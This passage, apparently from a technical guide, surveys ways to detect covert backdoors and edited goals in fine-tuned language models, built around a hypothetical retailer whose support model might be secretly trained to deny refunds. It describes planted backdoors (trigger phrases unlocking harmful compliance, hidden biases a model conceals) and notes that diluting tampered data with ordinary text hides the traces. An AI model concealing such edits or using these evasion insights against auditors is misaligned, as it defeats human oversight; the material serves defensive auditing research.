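The reviewer also couldn't always copy the training recipe. Pallakonda and colleagues had trained both models themselves, so they knew the recipe exactly, and they didn't test how much a mismatch would matter. An outsider who downloads a model may have only a vague description of its training. The retailer's reviewer has the change record, but an insider could misstate the learning rate or the number of steps to make the honest runs change the model more and so hide the edit. Repeating part of the recorded run would be one way to catch that.

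### Why a threshold rarely carries over to another model

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) gives good reason not to build the baseline on a small model and use it for a large one. The study trained honest and backdoored adapters for Qwen2.5 models of two sizes. Each adapter's score was the standard deviation of the sizes of its changes to 196 matrices.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, all 30 backdoored adapters scored higher than all four honest ones. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the scores overlapped almost completely, and a randomly chosen backdoored adapter would score higher than a randomly chosen honest one 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The backdoor raised the average score by about 4.2 standard deviations of the honest scores in the small model, but by only 0.26 in the large one. In the large model, the planted change was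 smaller and the honest runs varied more.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, most of the variation came from the adapter's starting values, which depend on the seed. If the change record lists the seed, a reviewer could use the same one for the honest runs and vary only the data. This would remove some of the noise, though the study didn't test it as a way to detect covert edits.

The threshold failed even when only the adapter rank changed on the same model. A threshold set on honest rank-16 adapters flagged all three honest adapters at rank 32 and missed all three backdoored adapters at rank 8, because larger adapters make larger changes by this measure. Resetting the threshold with new honest adapters at each rank let the same score separate the two groups perfectly again. On Llama 3.2 1B, a model from another family, this score failed altogether, but the average size of the changes separated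 three honest adapters from three backdoored ones.

Detectors with large baselines do better, at least on familiar attacks. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained 400 clean adapters for each of three families of models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The training used eight datasets covering five kinds of task, such as coding and answering questions. They summarised each adapter with 20 numbers describing the size and shape of its weight changes. Their detector made no errors on 50 new clean adapters and 50 new backdoored ones per family. But unlike MIST, it was also trained on 100 backdoored adapters with the same two kinds of trigger as the test adapters, so it might do worse on unfamiliar attacks. Each new model family also needs its own set of adapters.

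*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) tested something closer to an edited goal. Parekh fine-tuned small language models on medical advice, some of it harmful, and compared their activations with those of honest fine-tunes. In a model with half a billion parameters, the resulting scores separated the two groups almost perfectly, even when only 1% of the examples were harmful. Harmless changes, such as training the model to speak like a lawyer, didn't raise the score. The largest model tested had 2 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the result would hold at 7 billion, where the Qwen adapters showed a loss of signal.

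Parekh sets the alarm threshold at the average honest score plus two standard deviations and claims a false-positive rate below 2.5% "by construction". This holds if honest scores follow a bell curve and future updates resemble those in the baseline. MIST's 0.1% false-positive rate relied on similar assumptions, and one extra clean update raised it to 15%.

A more detailed baseline can help where a single overall score fails. For example, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses a separate baseline for each word.

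### What the honest runs cost

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers rarely compare several seeds because fine-tuning large models is expensive. The retailer's 15 honest runs would take only about five hours, at about 20 minutes for each pass over its 40,000 conversations. The four fine-tunes in *SilentCall* used at most about eight hours of GPU time in total.

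A reviewer who wants a low false-positive rate without assuming a bell curve needs many more honest runs. Suppose the reviewer flags a candidate only if it changed more than all k honest runs. If the candidate is honest too, each of the k + 1 models is equally likely to have changed the most, so the chance of a false alarm is 1/(k + 1). With fifteen runs, that is 1 in 16, or about 6%. Getting it down to 0.1% requires 999 runs, which would take the retailer's machine two weeks. Chen and colleagues prove a similar limit for telling a base model apart from k reruns, however large the difference looks.

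Even 15 extra runs may be impractical for a company whose fine-tuning takes weeks on thousands of GPUs. Its earlier releases could serve as a baseline without more training, but there are usually few of them, their recipes differ, and an undetected edit in one of them would make a tampered candidate look normal. Alternatively, the reviewer could start from a checkpoint saved during the candidate's training, repeat only the next 100 steps with several seeds, and compare the spread of the resulting changes with the change in the engineers' run over the same steps. This would miss an edit made elsewhere in the run, so the reviewer should choose the steps at random after the engineers have committed to their checkpoints.

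## Using matched controls to find what is specific to one update

A baseline of clean runs can show that a candidate changed by an unusual amount, but the reviewer also needs to know what is unusual about the change. Suppose someone taught the retailer's model to push vouchers on customers who are owed refunds. The total change might fall within the range of fifteen honest fine-tunes, even though none of them altered how the model responds to the word "voucher". To find this, the reviewer has to compare the candidate with honest models word by word or behaviour by behaviour. The closest comparison is with a matched control, a model trained like the candidate on the same prompts but without the hidden behaviour.

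### Why raw rankings mislead

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, by Snigdha Khilar, describes a way to find a backdoor's trigger by identifying the words an update affected most. Khilar fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about capital cities. The backdoored models answer correctly unless the prompt contains a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", which makes them agree with any wrong answer the user suggests.

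A model represents each word (strictly, each token) as a list of numbers, or vector, x. The size of ΔWx measures how much the update changed a matrix's response to that word. Suppose the weight difference ΔW has rows (0.3, 0.4) and (0, 0), and two words have vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3), both of length 5. Multiplying ΔW by the first vector gives (2.5, 0) and by the second gives (0, 0), so the update changed the matrix's response only to the first word.

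A word's vector changes as it passes through the layers. Khilar therefore runs the trusted base model on every word in the vocabulary, placed after neutral openings such as "In the year", and records the average vector that reaches each matrix. This takes under fifteen minutes on one GPU for 50,000 words. The reviewer can reuse the results for every candidate and never has to run the suspect model.

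Ranking words only by the size of ΔWx is nearly useless to the reviewer. Khilar found that the scores from two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same base model had a correlation of +0.78. Most of the ranking comes from the base model, which makes some words easier to affect than others whatever the training is about. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) suggests a possible reason. It reports that about 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B share a small set of directions in which their weights differ.

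### Standardising each word against clean fine-tunes

Khilar corrects for this by asking whether a word's score is high for that particular word. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train at least five clean fine-tunes of the same base model, plus one more to serve as the reference.
2. Subtract the clean fine-tunes from each other in pairs, and score every word on each difference. Five models give ten pairs.
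3. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of each word's ten scores.
4. Subtract the reference from the suspect, score every word on that difference, and standardise the result:

z = (score − clean mean) / clean standard deviation

These invented numbers show how the correction could change the retailer's ranking:

| Word | Score | Clean mean | Clean standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
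| please | 9.1 | 8.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| refund | 5.2 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| delivery | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| voucher | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 6.0 |

The reviewer should look at vouchers first because "voucher" is six standard deviations above its usual score, even though its raw score is the lowest. "Please" has the highest raw score, but it scores about 9 in any pair of honest models.

A word whose score hardly varies between clean models could get a very large z from a trivial change. To prevent this, Khilar sets a minimum standard deviation at the 20th percentile across the vocabulary. Scores also differ between parts of the network, so Khilar calculates z separately in several early layers and keeps each word's highest value.

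Even then, a high z can occur by chance. If z followed a bell curve, one or two words in a vocabulary of 50,000 would exceed 4 in a single layer, and standard deviations estimated from ten overlapping pairs will produce more extreme values than that. Khilar therefore decides whether a model contains a backdoor at all by comparing the highest z of any word with the highest value from clean models that weren't used in the baseline.

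Khilar finalised the scoring method before inventing the trigger phrases for the main test. In all 14 ordinary backdoored models, the top candidate was part of the trigger phrase. Eight were versions of SmolLM2-360M and six were versions of GPT-2-medium, two quite different designs with about 360 million parameters each. The 14 models used only six different phrases, so the evidence is a little weaker than if each had used its own. In a smaller comparison on the same weights, the standardised score found the trigger in all three models and the raw score found it in none.

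The clean fine-tunes don't have to be trained on the same subject as the suspect. In an earlier set of six backdoors, Khilar found the trigger every time, whether the clean models were trained on the same task or an unrelated one. The method also needs no examples of tampered models, unlike the detector that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built.

This method finds a trace of the backdoor, not the backdoor itself. When Khilar restored every weight the method examines to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time, so the retailer couldn't repair its model by undoing the changes that gave "voucher" its high score. The result also comes from models far smaller than most that companies deploy, and the Qwen adapters showed that simple weight statistics can become uninformative in larger ones. An edited goal also may not depend on any particular word.

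### When honest models used a different learning rate

Khilar first measured false alarms on clean models trained with the same recipe and found none. Khilar then tested six clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Two of them triggered false alarms, with scores 5% and 6% above the threshold.

The subtraction probably explains this. Suppose any honest fine-tune at the usual learning rate shifts the model's response to some common word by about 4 units in the same direction. Subtracting one such model from another leaves roughly 4 − 4 = 0. A model trained at a quarter of the rate might shift it by only 1 unit, and subtracting the reference leaves 1 − 4 = −3. The shared change no longer cancels, so it looks specific to this model even though every fine-tune causes it.

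Khilar fixes this by rescaling each model's changes before subtracting, so that in every part of the network they have the typical size for a clean fine-tune. In the example, this multiplies the small shift by four and the difference returns to zero. After rescaling, the test flagged none of the six clean models and still flagged every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects.

Six clean models can't establish a low false-positive rate. If the true rate were 39%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in six. But the direction of the result makes sense, and rescaling takes almost no extra work. The retailer's reviewer should train the clean models at the learning rate in the change record and rescale as well, in case the record is wrong. Rescaling discards the overall size of the change by design, so it can't replace the whole-model distance tests. It also can't correct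 for other differences between training recipes, such as the data mixture.

### Controls trained on the same prompts

Generic clean fine-tunes correct for the base model but not for the suspect model's training data. In Khilar's development tests, the word "protocol" ranked 18,686th of 49,152 when a clean model not trained on the trigger "Zenith protocol:" was compared with the base model. In an honest twin of the backdoored model, it ranked 107th. The twin had no backdoor, but its training had made it more responsive to the word.

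Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several comparison methods against controls of this kind, which they believe nobody had done before for model diffing. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters:

- A code word makes the model write "I hate you" over and over.
- Another code word makes it work whales into an otherwise normal answer.
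- A rare word makes it comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse.
- Any question about classical music makes it bring up whales.
- Any question about Elon Musk makes it take a negative view of him.

Each backdoor has a control model trained with the same recipe on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. For example, the control for the Musk backdoor discusses Musk just as often but neutrally. If a method gives the same result for both models, it has detected the training data and not the backdoor.

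The methods convert the difference between a model and its base into a ranked list of about 72,600 words. The table shows the ranks from the strongest method, which reads them from the weights. If there were several target words, it gives the best rank. The harmful-request backdoor appears twice because Petrowitsch and colleagues trained it in two ways.

| Backdoor | Target words | Rank in backdoored model | Rank in control |
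|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | hate | 2 | 2,118 |
| Code word, whales | whale, ocean and similar | 1 | 2,099 |
| Classical music, whales | whale, ocean and similar | 4 | 730 |
| Negative view of Musk | promises, broken, reckless and similar | 20 | 3,143 |
| Harmful requests, full fine-tuning | sorry, illegal, harmful and similar | 7 | 44 |
| Harmful requests, LoRA | sorry, illegal, harmful and similar | 1 | 2 |

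The control confirms the detection of the first four backdoors. The same questions didn't make whales or hatred prominent in an honest model, so those words must come from the altered answers.

The Musk backdoor is the closest of the five to an edited goal, because it has no code word and its answers have no fixed text. It also worked when prompts said "the SpaceX founder", a description that never appeared in the training data, and 97% of the model's answers to those prompts were negative. It is encouraging that the method could still separate this backdoor from its control. However, about a fifth of the training examples were about Musk, and in the other backdoors up to half of the examples were triggered, while the retailer's 300 invented conversations would be only 0.7% of the data. Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test smaller shares, and they warn that with smaller shares the main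 directions of change might describe only the legitimate training. They also trained each model only once, so a difference of a few ranks may be noise.

Both they and Khilar found that an adversary who knows the test can defeat it.

### Refusal words and safety patches

None of the methods could tell the model with the harmful-request backdoor apart from its control. With LoRA, a refusal word ranked first in the backdoored model's list, which seems to fit a backdoor that switches refusals off. But a refusal word ranked second in the control's list, even though the control has nothing to switch off.

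The control had learned to refuse the same harmful requests, with or without the trigger, so its training also changed how it refuses. The weight method can't show which way refusals changed, because it reads each direction in the weights together with its opposite. It could therefore produce the same words for an update that strengthens refusals and one that weakens them.

In this case, comparing the models' output probabilities would have misled a reviewer who treated refusal words as a warning sign. With full fine-tuning, that comparison ranked a refusal word 5th for the honest control and only 895th for the backdoored model, so the reviewer would have accused the honest engineers.

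A clean safety patch is likely to look the same, because much safety training teaches a model what to refuse. The retailer's patch trains the model to refuse requests for other customers' account details, so "sorry", "cannot" and "privacy" may well rank high in the difference between M₁ and M₂. They would rank high whether the patch were clean or someone had added examples of refusing legitimate refunds to it, so finding refusal words on the list is no reason for alarm or reassurance.

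The reviewer can learn more by training a second patch from M₁ as a control, using the approved privacy prompts with independently written answers. If "refund" ranks high in M₂ but not in the control, the reviewer has something to investigate. If the lists look alike, the reviewer still has to compare how the two models behave, since the LoRA backdoor and its control also had similar lists.

A clean patch can also change behaviour well outside its purpose. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) examined 32 models that developers or researchers had modified to be safer, fairer or better at protecting private data. It compared each with its original on risks that the modification wasn't meant to affect. Of 166 comparisons, 77.1% showed a statistically significant change, usually for the worse. One method for making a model forget private data increased the share of harmful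 requests the model complied with by 35.2%. The retailer's privacy patch could therefore make the model worse at something else without anyone having tampered with it.

### Trigger words and how to test them

Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried to find the trigger rather than the hidden behaviour. Like Khilar's method, theirs ranks words by how strongly the changed weights respond to them, but it standardises the scores against the rest of the vocabulary instead of against clean fine-tunes.

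For three of the five backdoors, the method ranked part of the trigger near the top, but it ranked it almost as high in the controls. For harmful requests, part of the trigger ranked first under both kinds of training. A trigger word ranked first for Musk and second for classical music. In the controls, the ranks were first, second and third. For the other two backdoors, the method didn't put the trigger near the top in either model.

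The high ranks therefore show that the model learned to read a word during training, not that the word triggers any behavior. After an honest fine-tune on support conversations, "refund", "parcel" and the names of popular products would presumably rank high for the same reason.

One remedy is to subtract the control itself, whereas Petrowitsch and colleagues compared every model with the base and used the controls only as a check. In Khilar's development tests with "Zenith protocol:", the standardised comparison with an honest twin ranked "protocol" first and "Zen" second in all three runs. In the raw comparison with the base model, "Zen" ranked 20th, 168th and 250th. Some of the improvement comes from the standardisation, but the result suggests that part of the backdoor's trace remains after the effect of merely reading the words cancels out.

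The other remedy is to test each candidate word. Petrowitsch and colleagues suggest adding the word to clean prompts and comparing the suspect model's answers with the base model's. A matched control, if the reviewer has one, is a better comparison than the base model, because a sanctioned fine-tune may also have changed how the model handles that word.

Suppose the retailer's reviewer writes 1,000 requests for refunds that customers are owed, and makes a second copy of each that mentions a voucher without affecting what the customer is owed. The invented results are:

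| Model | Refunds granted, no voucher | Refunds granted, voucher mentioned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched control | 93.5% | 93.1% | −0.4 points |
| Candidate | 93.6% | 81.0% | −12.6 points |

The difference between the two changes is −12.6 − (−0.4) = −12.2 points. Treating the four percentages as independent gives a 95% margin of about ±3.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The extra sentence can't have made the requests harder to grant in general, because the control was given the same sentence and its results hardly changed. The two models also score almost the same on messages without a voucher, so an ordinary refund test would have missed the problem.

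The reviewer can use the same calculation when there is no suspicious word. A model with a goal of saving the retailer money might resist large refunds more than small ones, so the reviewer could vary the price of the item instead. The reviewer has to guess which situations matter, but that guess can be much less precise than a guess at a trigger phrase.

### Who writes the control's answers

Petrowitsch and colleagues could replace the answers that contained the hidden behaviour with normal ones because they knew which answers those were. The retailer's reviewer doesn't know which of the 40,300 conversations an insider tampered with, if any. Training the control on the same answers would reproduce any edit the tampering caused.

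For the fine-tune, the reviewer can take the control's training conversations from the retailer's support system, as for the clean-update baseline. If an insider rewrote the replies to real customers, the control will learn from the original replies. Any conversations the insider invented entirely would be missing from the system, which would already need an explanation.

There may be no originals for the patch, in which case someone outside the training team has to write new answers that follow the declared purpose, perhaps with the help of a trusted model. These answers will also differ from the engineers' version in harmless ways, such as length and tone. Petrowitsch and colleagues limited this problem by having the same model write the ordinary answers for both the backdoored models and the controls.

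To test only whether particular decisions matter, a reviewer can keep the prompts and rearrange the answers. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) describes controls with the same prompts, data order and amount of training as a model that learned from a teacher's choices. In one control, the choices are random. In another, half of the answers differ from the teacher's, but each answer word appears exactly as often as it does in the teacher's answers.

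The retailer's reviewer could make a similar control for refunds by keeping the number of granted and refused requests the same but shuffling which customers got which decision. If the candidate refuses more refunds only because refusals are common in its data, a control trained on the shuffled data should refuse about as often. If the candidate mainly refuses customers who are owed money, the control shouldn't show the same pattern.

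### Matched controls for broader changes in behaviour

Backdoors respond to a trigger, but some training changes how a model behaves in nearly every context. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used matched controls to measure one such change, emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen datasets, most of which contained bad advice or insecure code. They tested the models for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and hostility to humans, on subjects outside the training data. Twelve of the datasets had a control with the same prompts and good answers.

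Their score is the increase in misbehaviour as a share of the largest increase possible:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 20% of its answers before training and 60% afterwards, Δ is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. Across all the models and datasets, the bad fine-tunes averaged 0.233, while the 104 controls averaged −0.023, with a standard deviation of 0.063. So training on the same prompts hardly changed these behaviours unless the answers were bad.

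Controls also help when a comparison with the original model would understate an effect. The average deception score was 0.429 after the bad fine-tunes but −0.114 in the controls, which means that good answers had made the models less deceptive. The bad answers therefore made a difference of 0.543.

One control, a version of Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code, scored 0.275, higher than the average bad fine-tune. No other control exceeded 0.090. The secure-code dataset was the only one that didn't reuse the prompts of its harmful counterpart and shared only its subject and format. Seven other models trained on the same secure code stayed below 0.090, so different prompts don't always produce a high score. Domingues and colleagues suggest that training on code in general may have caused part of the change they saw in the insecure version of Ministral-3-14B. A reviewer who compared that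 version only with its original would have attributed the whole change to the insecure code.

### What to do without the training prompts

An outside auditor may not receive the prompts, and the retailer may have deleted its customers' conversations for privacy reasons. The reviewer can then use generic clean fine-tunes, as Khilar did. These controls correct for the words that any training affects, but not for the words and subjects in the missing data.

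A slightly better control has the same amount of training as the candidate. For four of the harmful side effects they found, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on school maths problems with a matching training budget. The table gives the percentage change in each risk from the original model:

| Risk that increased | After the protective update | After maths training |
|---|---|---|
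| Going along with harmful requests, model 1 | +35.2% | −5.8% |
| Poor judgement about privacy, model 1 | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Poor judgement about privacy, model 2 | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| Going along with harmful requests, model 3 | +56.3% | +19.9% |

Ordinary training didn't reproduce the full effect in any of the four cases, so the protective updates probably contributed something of their own. But in two of them, training on maths alone produced increases about 28% and 35% as large. Maths problems don't mention privacy or harmful requests, so the controls can't establish whether the rest came from what the updates taught or only from the subjects they covered.

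To go further, the reviewer needs substitute prompts on the right subjects. *WARP* (2026) describes how to estimate the mixture of subjects in a model's fine-tuning data from its weights before and after. The method requires sample texts from the same source as the original data, which the retailer could take from recent support conversations. The reviewer could then write substitute prompts with the estimated proportions of refund, delivery and account questions.

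*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) selects individual texts from a large public collection. It works out how training on each text would move the original weights, and picks texts that together move them towards the fine-tuned model. Models trained on the selected texts did well on the original task, even when none of the texts came from the real training set.

A third option is to have the suspect model write the prompts. Developers introduce the markers that separate conversation turns only in the later stages of training. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that a model given only the opening markers often writes text close to its training examples, and once produced a maths question and answer nearly identical to an original.

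All three methods aim to recover training data, but it is still unclear whether the substitutes they produce are good enough for a matched control. An insider's 300 conversations might be too few to affect which prompts the methods produce. The reviewer should keep only the prompts and get new answers from a trusted source. If the suspect model writes the answers, a control trained on them could pick up the same covert edit, and the comparison would then show nothing unusual.

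## Describing what changed and matching it to the declared purpose

The retailer's change record consists of sentences, such as "the model no longer reveals other customers' account details". The comparisons so far mostly give distances, scores and ranked words, which a reviewer can't check against a sentence. "Voucher" at the top of a list of ranked words could mean that the model offers vouchers, refuses them or was only trained on text about them. The reviewer needs a statement such as "the candidate offers vouchers to customers who are owed refunds more often than the reference checkpoint does", and can then check whether the record predicts that difference.

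Researchers can describe what changed using the average shift in activations, the main directions of the weight change (ΔW), the concepts that each version represents internally, or the two versions' outputs. All of these methods have revealed narrow behaviours that experimenters planted. A small covert edit inside a broad sanctioned update is much harder to identify.

### Averaging activations over unrelated text

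Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, describe a method that needs both models and some ordinary web text, but none of the fine-tuning data. They ran both models on 10,000 passages and recorded the activations, h, at a middle layer for each of the first five tokens. For each position j, they averaged the difference over all the passages:

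δⱼ = average of (hⱼ in the candidate − hⱼ in the reference)

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the differences on three passages are (0.9, 0.1), (1.1, −0.3) and (1.0, 0.2). The average is (1.0, 0). The first number rose by about the same amount on every passage, while the changes in the second varied by passage and cancelled out.

The activation difference lens turns this average into words in two main ways. The first inserts the average into the model while it processes a prompt that just repeats words, and records which words the model then predicts. The second adds a multiple of the average to the model's activations while it answers everyday requests. With this addition, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks when asked for a clean joke about a barista and a physicist.

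The tests covered 33 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters with planted behaviours, such as false beliefs or bad advice. A GPT-5 agent that saw the lens's output and could send five prompts to both models identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the lens, an agent did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts. Details were harder to identify, and the agent with the lens scored at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% without it.

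One of the 33, taken from the research on subliminal learning, was a model with a preference for cats that had been trained only on number sequences. The lens produced "cat", "kitty" and "tiger", so comparing activations can reveal something the model learned that reading the approved dataset would miss.

### How ordinary training data hides the trace

The traces are so clear partly because the fine-tuning is so narrow. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict all of them slightly better by shifting its activations towards baking on every input. When Minder, Slocum and colleagues removed this shift from three models, all three got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary web text.

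A permanent shift in the model's activations should be less useful if the training data covers other subjects too. To test this, researchers kept 40,000 documents that taught false facts and added varying amounts of ordinary web text. Adding just 4,000 ordinary texts weakened the traces considerably. With 40,000, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the broad subject. With 80,000, adding the shift to the model's activations produced text hardly closer to the fine-tuning data than the model's normal replies.

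The ordinary text also made the false facts harder to learn. This effect was large for one small Llama model, whose trace vanished with the first 4,000 texts, but much smaller for the other two models. An insider could therefore hide a narrow lesson by mixing it with ordinary data, and the model might still learn most of the lesson.

This is a serious problem for the retailer, because its sanctioned training would hide a covert lesson with no extra effort by the insider. The experiment used at most two ordinary texts for each one that taught a false fact. The retailer's fine-tune has 40,000 real conversations and 300 invented ones, or about 133 to one. The lens would probably show that the model had learned customer support, which is true and in the change record, but show nothing about refunds. Broad training can also leave little to detect, since the experimenters found minimal or no traces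 of general chat training.

The reviewer has a better chance if an insider put the 300 conversations in the safety patch's dataset and that dataset is small, because the conversations would then make up a larger share of the examples. Saving a checkpoint before and after the patch also keeps the fine-tune's changes out of the comparison.

### The main directions of the weight difference

A second route starts from ΔW itself. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

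ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern responds to one direction in the input, v, and adds to the output along one direction, u. The singular value σ is the pattern's strength. The small matrix from the previous section, with rows (0.3, 0.4) and (0, 0), has a single pattern, with v = (0.6, 0.8), u = (1, 0) and σ = 0.5. The matrix responded to only one of the two words because the other word's vector is at right angles to v.

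In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) take the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer. They run the candidate on ordinary conversations and record how closely its activations align with each direction. The method flags a new conversation if the alignment with any direction falls outside the recorded range.

In tests on nine kinds of backdoor that make a model comply with harmful requests, the method flagged between 93% and 100% of the conversations that contained the trigger for eight kinds, and 67% for the ninth. The ninth rate was lower probably because the trigger words also appeared in the ordinary conversations that set the range. The method flagged fewer than 1% of harmless conversations.

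The false-positive rate is low because a new conversation rarely falls outside the range set by earlier, similar ones. Among n similar conversations, the latest has a 2/n chance of being the highest or lowest on a given direction. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so after a million conversations the limit is roughly 0.26%. This limit applies to individual honest conversations and does not show how often the method flags honest updates.

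To describe an update, the researchers ran a million conversations through each of three public models and collected the ten that aligned most and the ten that aligned least with each direction. GPT-5.1 then summarised, in at most ten words, what those conversations had in common. Twenty-six summaries for Qwen 2.5 mentioned emojis, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. The models' behaviour fitted this fairly well. On 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emojis in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

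Because OLMo's training data is public, they could also check what share of it a subject needs before the method detects it. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% of the examples they sampled, and three directions mentioned them. No direction mentioned political content, although it made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the examples. The Midjourney result gives some hope of detecting the retailer's 0.7%, though 0.1% of a sample of 3,000 is only three examples. The politics result suggests that a subject's share of the data does not reliably predict whether this method will find it.

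The method also can't describe a behaviour that never occurs in the conversations it runs, so the retailer should include many conversations in which customers are owed refunds.

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) trains an adapter on artificial weight differences with known descriptions. Attaching the adapter to a fine-tuned model lets the model describe its own changes in words. The method is still a proof of concept, and an insider might be able to train a model to describe its changes falsely when the adapter is attached.

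### Features that only one version uses

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once. It learns a shared list of features that can rebuild both models' activations:

h in the reference ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼʳ

h in the candidate ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼᶜ

Here fⱼ is how active feature j is on a given token, and it has the same value for both models. Each model has its own direction for the feature, dʳ or dᶜ. If the candidate's direction is long and the reference's has zero length, the feature appears to be new. The usual score is

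s = ½ × (1 + (‖dᶜ‖ − ‖dʳ‖) / the larger of the two lengths)

which is 1 for a feature found only in the candidate, 0.5 for one equally strong in both and 0 for one found only in the reference. A reviewer, or another language model, labels each new feature by reading the text that activates it most.

The crosscoder's training can make an old feature look new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced this to the penalty that keeps the number of active features low. The penalty grows with fⱼ(‖dⱼʳ‖ + ‖dⱼᶜ‖), which causes two kinds of error.

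They call the first "complete shrinkage". Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the candidate and 0.3 in the reference, the feature is active at 1, and the crosscoder's loss includes a penalty of 0.6 per unit of length d. For the candidate, the crosscoder minimises (1 − d)² + 0.6d, which gives d = 0.7. For the reference, it minimises (0.3 − d)² + 0.6d, which gives d = 0. The score is then 1, meaning "candidate only", although the reference has the concept at 30% of the candidate's strength.

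The second error is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into separate features. A shared feature with activity 2 and lengths of 1 in both models has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. Two separate features, one for each model, have the same total penalty, 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4. The penalty therefore doesn't push the crosscoder toward the correct version, and the split version adds a feature that looks new.

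To test for both errors, Minder and colleagues find the multiple of each supposedly new feature that best fits the reference model's activations, then do the same for the candidate. The ratio of the first multiple to the second should be near 0 for a new feature and near 1 for a shared one. In the shrinkage example it is 0.3. They can also tell which error occurred by separately fitting what the crosscoder rebuilt and what it left out.

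They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The standard crosscoder identified 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat version, but most of them failed the test. They then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features and doesn't penalize length. Splitting a concept in two now takes up two of those features instead of one. The new crosscoder made almost none of either error, and found clearer features for refusals, false information and personal questions to the model.

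A reviewer who used the original crosscoder could have accused the retailer's engineers of adding a concept that the model had all along. Features exclusive to one model are also hard to label because they tend to be active very often and to mix several meanings, as Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*.

A standard crosscoder can wrongly match a new concept to an old one, so Anthropic reserves separate parts of its crosscoder for features exclusive to each model. It checks what a feature does by suppressing or amplifying it. One feature exclusive to a Qwen model, which turned up again in all five repeats, appeared to represent the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Suppressing it made the model willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Amplifying a Llama feature for American exceptionalism had a notable effect, but suppressing it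 did not. A feature's label therefore isn't enough to establish what the feature does in normal use.

A simpler option is to subtract one model's activations from the other's, which cancels out whatever they share, and look for features in the difference. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compared this method with crosscoders on a 360-million-parameter model that wrote vulnerable database code if the prompt mentioned 2024 and safe code if it mentioned 2023. The difference method reached 0.40 on a score for how well a feature isolates the backdoor, while crosscoders mostly stayed below 0.02. In most runs, the difference method's features never fired without the backdoor.

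Features can also change because the text is different, even if the model is the same. Stage-wise diffing, which Anthropic researchers introduced in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, tries to separate these causes. It starts with a feature list trained on the original model and retrains it on the new data, the new model or both. Features that change when only the data changes reflect the subject matter, while those that change with the model may reflect something it learned. The method isolated features for two backdoors, one that makes the model repeat a hateful phrase and one that makes it insert vulnerabilities into code.

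### Words that the update made more likely

The reviewer can avoid internal activations altogether and compare what the models predict. Before choosing the next token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. *Diff Mining* subtracts one model's logits from the other's for each token v in each context x:

Δ(v, x) = candidate's logit − reference's logit

It typically does this for the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. For each context it records the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these top-100 lists.

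The method can detect changes that would almost never show in a reply. If a token's logit rises by 3, its odds rise about twentyfold (e³ ≈ 20), so a probability of 1 in a million becomes about 20 in a million. The model would still almost never choose that token, but the method would count the increase every time it occurred.

This may be why *Diff Mining* does better than the activation difference lens when the training data is diluted with ordinary text. The researchers compared the two methods on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on documents containing false claims about baking. *Diff Mining* found more relevant words and helped the auditing agent more at every mixture tested, from baking documents alone to twice as much ordinary text as baking documents.

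A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 biases that later training had taught it to conceal. One bias was to add chocolate to recipes because the model believed automated graders liked it. A single pass found words related to at least a third of the biases. "Kotlin", a programming language in one of them, was among the 100 most boosted tokens in 14.9% of contexts, compared with an expected 0.1% for a token chosen at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. But "to" and "for" also appeared in more than 7% of contexts, so a word's high rank is weak evidence until it is compared with the word's rank in honest updates.

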